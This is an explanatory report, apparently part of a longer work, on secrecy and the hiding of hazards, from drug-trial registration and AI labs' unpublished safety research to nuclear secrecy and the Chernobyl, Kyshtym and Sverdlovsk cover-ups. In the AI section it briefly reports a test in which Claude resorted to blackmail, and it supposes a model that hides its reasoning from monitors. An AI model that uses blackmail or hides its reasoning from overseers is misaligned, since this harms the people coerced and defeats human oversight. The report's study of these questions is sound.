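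This is unusually good evidence because the researchers had a nearly complete list of trials for each drug. They could not tell, however, whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. They also studied benefits rather than side effects, and only for approved drugs.

Turner and colleagues counted some trials as unpublished even though they had appeared in articles that combined several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that only nine of the 74 trials were missing entirely. Another 23 appeared only in pooled articles, which gave the individual result on the original question for just 22% of them. A company could truthfully say that it had published a trial while leaving doctors unable to find out whether the drug had worked in it.

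### Why registration works

Registration works because researchers have to reveal that a study exists before anyone knows its result. In Pozen's terms, this turns a deep secret into a shallow one. If no result appears, outsiders know what to ask for, and the company can't claim that it never ran the study. Hashing a finished result doesn't do this, because outsiders can't tell what other results the author left unhashed.

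A register also makes researchers choose their main measure of success in advance. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes. With the usual statistical threshold, the drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one of them. The chance that it appears beneficial on at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Making researchers name their main outcome first therefore cuts the chance that they can report a false success from about 40% to 2.5%.

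Doctors benefit from a trial register only if it is public. The FDA had the full results of the antidepressant trials all along, but doctors mostly relied on journals. Turner's team had to get the reviews of the eight older drugs from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom of information requests. A public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance.

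Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had registered none of the 30 trials from before 2000 ahead of publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. They had registered all 25 trials from 2000 on, and only two (8%) showed such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to call that their main result, between 48% and 56% of the trials would have looked positive, close to the earlier 57%.

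Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, because other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. But they found no sign that researchers had switched from placebos to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Most large trials funded by the institute were published, so the older trials' success rate probably owed more to the choice of outcomes than to missing studies. The trials were publicly funded, which suggests that researchers can produce a misleading record without a company telling them to.

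Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found more direct evidence when they repeated the antidepressant comparison with four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. Six of the other eight were never published, and none of those six had a number in a public register. All 22 trials that had a number were published in a journal in some form. This is only weak evidence that registration makes a trial harder to hide, because five of the six unpublished trials were of the same drug and may simply have been older.

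Registration also needs enforcement. Turner and colleagues note that US authorities had left more than $5 billion in possible fines for late or missing results uncollected, and that many journals still published unregistered trials.

### Unpublished safety research at AI companies

Frontier AI companies also leave some of their safety research unpublished. In 2025 a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, asked current and former employees why. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former OpenAI employee remembered being mostly free to publish. Two people at Anthropic said that the company published safety work even when it might hurt business, but weighed the value of each paper against the effort and the risk of misuse. Calvin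 French-Owen, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote separately that much of its safety work was never published.

The accounts of four unnamed people can't establish how much research a company withholds, and they differ about OpenAI. The MATS participant was confident that companies kept some safety research internal, but much less sure why. Most of this withholding probably has an innocent explanation. Writing a paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next project, and many results are too small to be worth it. Other results would help people attack a model. Safety research can also make a product more capable, as it did when companies used human ratings to train chatbots, so a company may treat the work as an ordinary trade secret.

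Companies have some incentive to hide bad results. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail in a made-up scenario. Many news articles attacked Claude, although Anthropic had volunteered the information. A company that ran similar tests and kept quiet would have avoided the criticism. A company may also want to keep a useful safety technique to itself. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

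Withholding a safety technique is different from hiding a known hazard, as DuPont did from its workers. If OpenAI finds a better way to monitor its models and doesn't publish it, other companies may waste months rediscovering it or release a less safe model in the meantime, which could do great harm. The closer parallels to DuPont are second-hand reports that DeepMind held back results unflattering to its models, and employees' accounts of dangerous behaviour in unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

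For asbestos and PFAS, historians can name the finding, the people who withheld it and the workers who were not told. Nobody has published comparable evidence against a frontier AI company. We can't conclude much from this either way, because Simpson's letters took more than forty years to become public and the AI companies' internal records are only a few years old.

A register of safety tests would make such concealment easier to detect. Before a test, a company would record which model it was testing, what it was looking for and what score would count as dangerous. It could not then loosen the standard unnoticed, as DuPont did with the liver tests. Registering every test would be impractical, though, because an AI researcher may run hundreds in a week and change them along the way, whereas a drug trial takes months or years. The register would probably have to cover only the tests a company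 relies on when deciding whether to use or release a model.

Such a register would miss hazards that nobody was looking for. Gardner was studying how asbestos dust scars the lungs when he found tumours in his mice, so an entry for his experiment would not have mentioned cancer. Someone has to have a duty to report discoveries like his. US law already placed such a duty on chemical companies, and newer laws require AI developers to report some incidents. DuPont was under the US duty for decades, but it judged for itself whether it had anything to report.

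## Did nuclear secrecy keep knowledge from rivals?

The physicists who first kept nuclear research secret wanted to hide their methods from Nazi Germany. Their secrecy delayed some rivals, but by less than many people later believed. The cost of the factories and the difficulty of getting the right materials delayed rivals for longer.

### How physicists began to censor themselves

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. This splitting, called fission, releases energy, and if it also releases enough neutrons to split more atoms, it can become a self-sustaining chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933. He gave his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

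Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs Szilard's next steps from letters, telegrams and interviews. In February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warned him that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and promised a cable if they agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" But he agreed to accept a majority decision, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia group's papers.

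At the end of March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, but the journals would delay printing them. The physicists would also share the manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Like the sealed notes at the Académie des sciences, this would protect their credit for being first without publication. Two leading British physicists supported the plan.

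Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and his team feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees with little standing backed it. An American news service had wrongly reported that a laboratory in Washington had beaten them to their latest result. They also doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany. Their doubts were reasonable. If ten laboratories each had a 95% chance of keeping silent, all ten would do so only about 60% of the time.

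On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, which is still enough for a chain reaction. Physicists in Germany wrote to the German education ministry and War Office, and George Thomson decided to warn the British government. Both countries soon had official research programmes.

Self-censorship worked better a year later, when Europe was at war. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper about turning common uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the first step in Turner's process. They had not seen the connection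 with fission. Other physicists, some as far away as Britain, protested the letter's publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he chaired. The committee's physicists read each paper and withheld the sensitive ones, promising to publish them eventually under their original dates. Within weeks they controlled everything American scientists published on fission, with no help from the government.

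It is hard to show that any single withheld paper made much difference. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that German physicists had the idea of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, so Turner's decision to withhold his paper delayed them by two months at most. Soviet physicists did not have the idea. They could have read the neptunium letter in 1940, but they paid no attention to it until 1943, when spies told them about plutonium.

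### The graphite measurements

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually made the same request.

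German scientists then made their own measurement, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best-known success credited to nuclear secrecy, but Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt it.

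In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg packed graphite bricks from the manufacturer Siemens into a sphere around a neutron source. They measured how far the neutrons spread and used this formula:

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ measures how readily the graphite absorbs neutrons, σₛ measures how readily it scatters them, N is the number of atoms in a given volume, and L is the distance the neutrons typically spread. Bothe found L to be about 36 centimetres, which gave an absorption of 9.2 millibarns (a barn is the unit physicists use for the likelihood of a nuclear reaction). He then burned some graphite, found that the impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the other 7.5 to carbon itself. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that carbon would be useless above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe's figure was uncertain by about 1 millibarn either way,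 and he concluded that graphite would not work with natural uranium.

The modern figure for neutron absorption in pure carbon is 3.15 millibarns. Bothe used too low a value for scattering, which inflated his answer by about a fifth, but Fermi used almost the same value. Boron in the graphite caused most of the error. It absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few atoms per million affect the result, and much of it escapes as vapour when graphite burns, so Bothe did not find it in the ash.

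Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, began to correct the error within three months. He found about seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite, and a trace of cadmium. In modern units, the boron adds 0.000007 × 619 barns, or 4.3 millibarns. Adding 3.15 millibarns for the carbon and about 0.25 for the cadmium gives 7.7 millibarns, which agrees with Bothe's measurement once we correct the scattering value.

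Bothe apparently never heard about Hanle's result directly. The German Army Ordnance Office ran the project and passed reports only to people it thought needed them, so secrecy kept the correction from the man who had made the mistake. But the officials who made the decision noted the boron in their February 1942 review and still rejected graphite, because they thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

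Park and colleagues think the officials were right. Manufacturers made the best graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. Siemens imported this coke from the United States until January 1940, then turned increasingly to coke from coal, when Germany did not have enough coke for its steelworks. The Siemens graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts of boron per million by weight, compared with 3.4 for the dirtiest graphite that Fermi's group considered.

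The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. In January 1941 Fermi burned a sample and also found less than half the expected absorption in the ash. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but a physicist at National Carbon, the largest graphite company, told him the loss would be small. The problem became manageable in the winter of 1941–42, when two physicists visited a firm in Pennsylvania that had found unusually pure petroleum coke nearby. The government then took over National Carbon's production. The company's staff raised the furnaces to about 3,000°C and washed the workers' clothes in boron-free soap. They reduced the impurities to 1.4 parts per million, and Fermi's reactor started on 2 December 1942.

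The Germans would not have learned much from Fermi's secret figure. He had measured 3.0 millibarns, partly by luck, and Werner Heisenberg had predicted the same number in 1939. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, which the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

Withholding the figure was still a sensible gamble. An American measurement might have made Bothe suspect his sample, and a Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. That would have helped with measurements, but the Americans wanted 250 tons for their first large reactor. The secrecy also left British scientists unaware that they had mismeasured graphite too, until the Americans told them. Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety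 organisation. She concluded that he probably slowed the German project, though perhaps with little effect, because it fell far behind for other reasons (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

### What the Soviets learned from silence and from spies

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how he inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. He had reason to notice, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published their discovery that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and no American had responded. JF Ptak Science Books reproduces a passage in which Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, recalled that this lack of response helped convince the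 Soviets that the West was working on a bomb.

In Pozen's terms, the American censors had turned a deep secret into a shallow one. They might have hidden the secret better if well-known physicists had kept publishing harmless papers, but those physicists were busy. Ord isn't sure there was any realistic way to avoid the problem.

Spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists had explained two months earlier how to build a uranium bomb. The head of the American uranium committee had filed his copy without sharing it, so the Soviets may have seen the summary before most American nuclear scientists knew of the report. By 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was handing over detailed designs. Historians often estimate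 that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

### Possibility, principle and production

Three kinds of nuclear secret lasted for very different lengths of time. The fact that an atomic bomb was possible became public on 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Ord considers this one of the most important secrets, because a government that tries to build a bomb and fails gets nothing for its money. Officials who think a bomb would be worth five times what the programme costs should start only if they put the chance of success above 20%. A cautious adviser in 1941 might have said 10%, but nobody could say that after Hiroshima, and the Soviets immediately expanded their programme. In September 2026, a rumour that someone had solved two famous problems was enough for OpenAI to start work on Navier–Stokes.

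The US government chose to reveal much of how the bomb worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), expected his scientists to talk once they went home, so he commissioned a public history to set out what they could discuss. The government released this history, known as the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium, but left out implosion, the difficult technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down, but officials deleted it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

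The Soviet Union and Britain knew much about how to make a bomb years before they could make one. The Soviet Union had very detailed information about the implosion bomb by October 1945 but did not test its first bomb until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos but did not test one until 1952. Scientific work accounted for only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while the plants at Oak Ridge, which were mainly for separating uranium, accounted for 60%. Access to uranium also mattered. The United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, and uranium that the Soviets found in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year.

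Even this barrier became lower. Wartime engineers had given up on separating uranium with centrifuges, but after the war small teams made them work using engineering techniques that already existed. Ord estimates that centrifuges are about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

### What secret patents cost American inventors

Secrecy can slow a country's own inventors along with its rivals. The US Patent Office issued 11,182 secrecy orders between July 1940 and June 1945, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. An inventor who received one could not disclose the invention, could not appeal, and risked two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

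Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, which would have skewed a simple comparison between secret patents and others. Gross therefore compared each secret patent with others in the same field and year, and checked how the difference changed over the war. Secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years afterwards, so the orders seem to have reduced follow-on work for a few years but not permanently.

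Gross found this effect only for companies outside the government's wartime research programme. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers, which may have kept follow-on work going. Small companies that had many applications made secret were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, a difference that lasted until at least 1960. They may have cut their research or continued it without patenting the results. At DuPont, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues, compared with about 10% of terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy.

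The orders kept inventions out of print. Until 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in patents and books than other new words. Their use jumped that year. But a count of printed words can't detect spying, and Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

### Secret from birth

Under ordinary classification, an official decides that a document is secret. Congress went further in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Information about how to design or make nuclear weapons, or to produce the material for them, is "restricted data" from the moment it exists until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". A physicist who has never worked for the government could break the law by publishing a weapon design she came up with herself.

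The courts have barely tested this doctrine. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the design together without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information. The magazine then published the article, and no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

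Some people want the government to classify AI research in a similar way, to keep dangerous methods from criminals and hostile states. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, regard the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent but expect First Amendment problems. A ban on publishing research is a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That is hard to show for a paper that makes training somewhat cheaper, even if many such papers together make dangerous models possible.

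Mark and Scher think the law would treat a model's weights differently from the ideas behind it. People write, read and discuss training algorithms, so courts would probably count these as speech. People don't discuss individual weights, which mainly serve as instructions to a machine, so the government could restrict the release of weights more easily than the publication of a method. Either restriction would be awkward to enforce, since prosecutors may have to reveal more of a secret in court to prove that someone leaked it.

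A born-secret rule for AI would also cover far more people than the nuclear one. Most American nuclear weapons research took place in government laboratories, whereas hospitals, search engines and weapons designers all use the same AI methods. A loosely worded rule could also cover information about hazards. If a university researcher found that a popular model hid its reasoning from monitors, she might need the government's permission to say so.

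### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list several reasons for caution in comparing AI with nuclear technology. Governments paid for early nuclear technology and guarded it closely, but private companies develop most AI, and knowledge of it is international and largely public. AI already has great economic value, so a rival has a reason to copy it even without a war.

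The lead that AI companies can protect is short. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Both estimates leave out the stronger models that companies have not released, so the real lead is larger, though probably still far shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs.

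One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because a developer that distils a rival's model has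 little reason to publish its training data.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has no close nuclear equivalent. The Soviets could not make plutonium by watching a bomb explode, but a rival can reproduce some of an AI model's abilities by training on the answers it sells. A company can prevent this completely only by keeping the model internal, which also keeps independent researchers from testing it. Production may be easier to restrict than knowledge, as it was with uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on the comparison and finds that several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of bomb material.

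Researchers who have studied nuclear secrecy with AI in mind disagree about its value. Grace gives Szilard some credit, since his early efforts seem to have encouraged the more effective censorship that followed. Ord is more pessimistic, estimating that even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. He concludes that companies can't postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful AI, because rivals would leave them no time for it. His estimate is rough, and by his own dates the idea of plutonium took nearly three years to reach the Soviets. But the gaps that Raschka and Epoch AI found make his conclusion more convincing.

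According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe worry that secrecy harms an organisation's own decisions and destroys the trust that cooperation needs. The bomb offers examples of both. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy, although they had thought about an arms race more carefully than most politicians. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, but Winston Churchill refused. Soviet spies had already reported the project, so his refusal protected little and gave Stalin another reason for suspicion.

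The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if competing AI developers share their scientific results and code, the leader's advantage shrinks, and so does the time it can spend on safety without being overtaken. A company with a six-month lead can delay a model for four months to fix a dangerous flaw and still be first, but with a three-month lead, the same delay would put it behind. Bostrom makes an exception for safety techniques, which he thinks developers should share, because a rival that learns how to make its model safer is less dangerous to everyone.

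He is less sure about openness on capabilities, which could also tighten a race. The American bomb programme is a strong example of the opposite danger, that ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race. Its scientists joined largely because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, yet the Allies did surprisingly little spying on German progress. The German army gave up the project in early 1942, months before American spending rose sharply that autumn. Ord thinks racing was still reasonable, given what the Allies knew. But Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

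## What errors and accidents did classified programmes hide?

Classified programmes hid a dangerous fault in a type of power reactor, an explosion of nuclear waste, a leak of anthrax, the fallout from a bomb test, and experiments on hospital patients. The physicists who censored themselves in 1940 wanted to keep methods from an enemy. Governments later extended the same secrecy to hazards, and the people who most needed the information were often their own employees and citizens.

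### How the Chernobyl reactor could speed up during a shutdown

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a large Soviet design with a graphite moderator. The water that cooled the core also absorbed some of the neutrons. Steam absorbed far fewer, so when the water boiled, more neutrons were free to split uranium. The power could then rise and boil still more water. Other effects usually limited this feedback, but they could fail to at low power.

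Operators controlled the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. The designers had hung a length of graphite below the absorbing part of most rods, to keep water out of the channel when an operator raised the absorber. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that lowering a fully raised rod increased the reaction at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds. When the rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

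The danger depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. Soviet investigators later calculated that an emergency shutdown, in which all the rods go in together, slowed the reaction strongly if the core already held the equivalent of about 30 rods. With 15, the minimum the rules allowed, the shutdown had only a weak effect in the first six seconds. With seven, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. An operator who had raised too many rods could therefore destroy the reactor by pressing the emergency button.

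### The warnings at Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 an operator at the Leningrad plant, the first with RBMK reactors, disconnected the wrong generator and the reactor shut down. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs what followed, mostly from memoirs. The crew were under pressure to meet production targets, so they raised nearly all the control rods to restart the reactor quickly. Part of the core overheated, a fuel channel burst, and the plant released radioactive material without warning the nearby town.

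The Leningrad plant belonged to the secretive Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made nuclear weapons and was also responsible for the reactor's design. The ministry investigated the accident itself, and in 1976 its experts recognised that the design had contributed to it and recommended a faster emergency shutdown. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the fuel channel. The Energy Ministry was about to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, yet its staff could neither join the investigation nor read its findings. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the Leningrad control room the day after the accident and asked to see the log. The staff refused because their director had forbidden them to share such information with Energy Ministry employees.

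One lesson did reach Chernobyl, in the form of a rule that operators must keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, staff there thought the rule was for keeping the power even across the core. They didn't know that if they broke it, shutting down the reactor could make it explode.

Physicists measured the rod effect in late 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl. According to a Soviet letter translated by Forgotten Chernobyl, lowering 24 emergency rods at Ignalina added only about 3% of the reactivity that would make a reactor run away almost instantly, which may explain why few people were alarmed. But scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, which oversaw the science behind the design, warned that a shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that a fuller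 analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the effect. He said he would limit how many rods operators could fully raise and promised to change the design, but he did neither. The IAEA advisers concluded that people had apparently forgotten about it. Secrecy is therefore only part of the explanation. It kept the causes of the Leningrad accident from Chernobyl's managers, but eight years later the plants received a warning and nobody made them act on it. A regulator could have made them act, but until 1984 the committee responsible for nuclear safety was a division of the ministry that had designed the reactor.

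### How the operators got the blame

On the night of the accident, the Chernobyl crew were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power fell unexpectedly to 30 megawatts. The crew raised most of the control rods and brought the power back up to 200 megawatts, though the test plan called for at least 700. They probably did not know how few rods were left in the core, since the computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They began the test anyway and pressed the emergency button less than a minute later. The power surged and the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months.

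In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the crew had caused the Chernobyl accident through "an extremely improbable combination of violations". They did not mention that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The IAEA's advisers had almost no independent evidence and found the explanation plausible. Western analysts later had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet data and proposed the rod effect as another cause. Soviet experts admitted in 1987 that the effect existed. In 1991 a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg reviewed the case against the operators, and the IAEA's advisers revised their conclusions the following year.

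| Criticism of the crew in 1986 | The advisers' view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No rule forbade it |
| They switched off the emergency cooling | The chief engineer could allow this and had done so, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
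| They ran all eight main pumps | No rule forbade it, though some of the flows were too high |
| They left too few rods in the core | This did break the rules, but the crew did not know why it was so dangerous |

The advisers still thought the crew had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, rejected even the revised account. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International that if a reactor can explode under conditions its operators can't avoid, the authorities should ban it rather than explain the danger to them. Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the design, but the advisers agreed that the reactor had fallen well short of Soviet safety standards from the start.

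Less than six weeks after the explosion, Soviet officials announced the main technical improvements, including a higher minimum number of rods. Engineers had suggested several of the eventual changes years earlier. The advisers also blamed pressure to produce electricity, poor safety analysis and a failure to learn from the American accident at Three Mile Island, so more openness alone might not have saved the reactor. But they were confident that an independent review would have found the design faults.

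### The Kyshtym explosion

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant near Kyshtym in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The tank's cooling had failed, and the waste had dried out and heated to about 350°C. The authorities evacuated more than 11,000 people and made farmers slaughter their animals and bury their crops, but did not say why (Rabl, 2012, *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*). The regional press speculated that the strange colours in the sky were polar lights. The Soviet Union first admitted the explosion nearly 32 years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

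In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, told Western readers about the disaster. He later worked out its extent from Soviet ecology papers that mentioned radioactivity in lakes and streams without giving its source. Many American experts did not believe him. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes a 1979 article in which William Stratton and his colleagues argued that the cooling of waste tanks could be "made highly reliable", so an explosion was very unlikely. They also found it hard to believe that such a large area could be contaminated with hardly anyone mentioning it for twenty years. They had in effect treated the success of Soviet secrecy as evidence that there was nothing to hide. Scientists at Oak Ridge, another American nuclear laboratory, supported Medvedev, and Soviet files later showed that he was largely right.

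Rabl says that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry. An internal CIA memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), is good evidence for part of this. Its author advised against publishing an account, partly because Americans were in an "intense debate" over nuclear power and waste storage. But the author called the explosion of a waste store "a scientifically incredible event", so at least some of the agency's experts did not know what had happened. The American silence was also incomplete. According to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a citizens' group had already obtained CIA files on the accident, and papers from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission mention a January 1978 letter in which the Energy Department described the accident to a congressman.

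Information about the accident would have been useful in the United States, where the Hanford plutonium plant also stored its waste in tanks. Secrecy also encouraged exaggerated rumours of hundreds of deaths, but a 2017 study of the exposed population attributed only 27 of 1,426 cancers to the accident.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. The Soviet Union kept foreign investigators out for years. After its collapse, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues tested both explanations in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994).

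The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team compiled a list of patients from a government list of the dead, gravestones, notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and relatives. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace were both known, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five patients who normally had no reason to be in the strip had attended army reserve classes there, which began on 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April but seldom did so again that month. Animals had also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Infected meat would not have produced human and animal cases along a single line.

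During the outbreak, officials warned people about uninspected meat and burned it at checkpoints. They also vaccinated tens of thousands of people in the district where most of the victims lived, and gave antibiotics to patients' households. They did not warn people that they had inhaled spores, which can take weeks to cause illness. In the team's table of cases, at least 18 of the people who died had their first symptoms on 15 April or later, about two weeks after the leak. Doctors could have offered antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind, which might have saved some of the 18.

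The false story also misled foreign experts. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report that Matthew Meselson, who later led the investigation, told the US Senate in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He had reasons to doubt the American account. It relied largely on second-hand reports, and the agencies behind it had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a claim that had not held up. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Wampler and Blanton say maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

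### Castle Bravo

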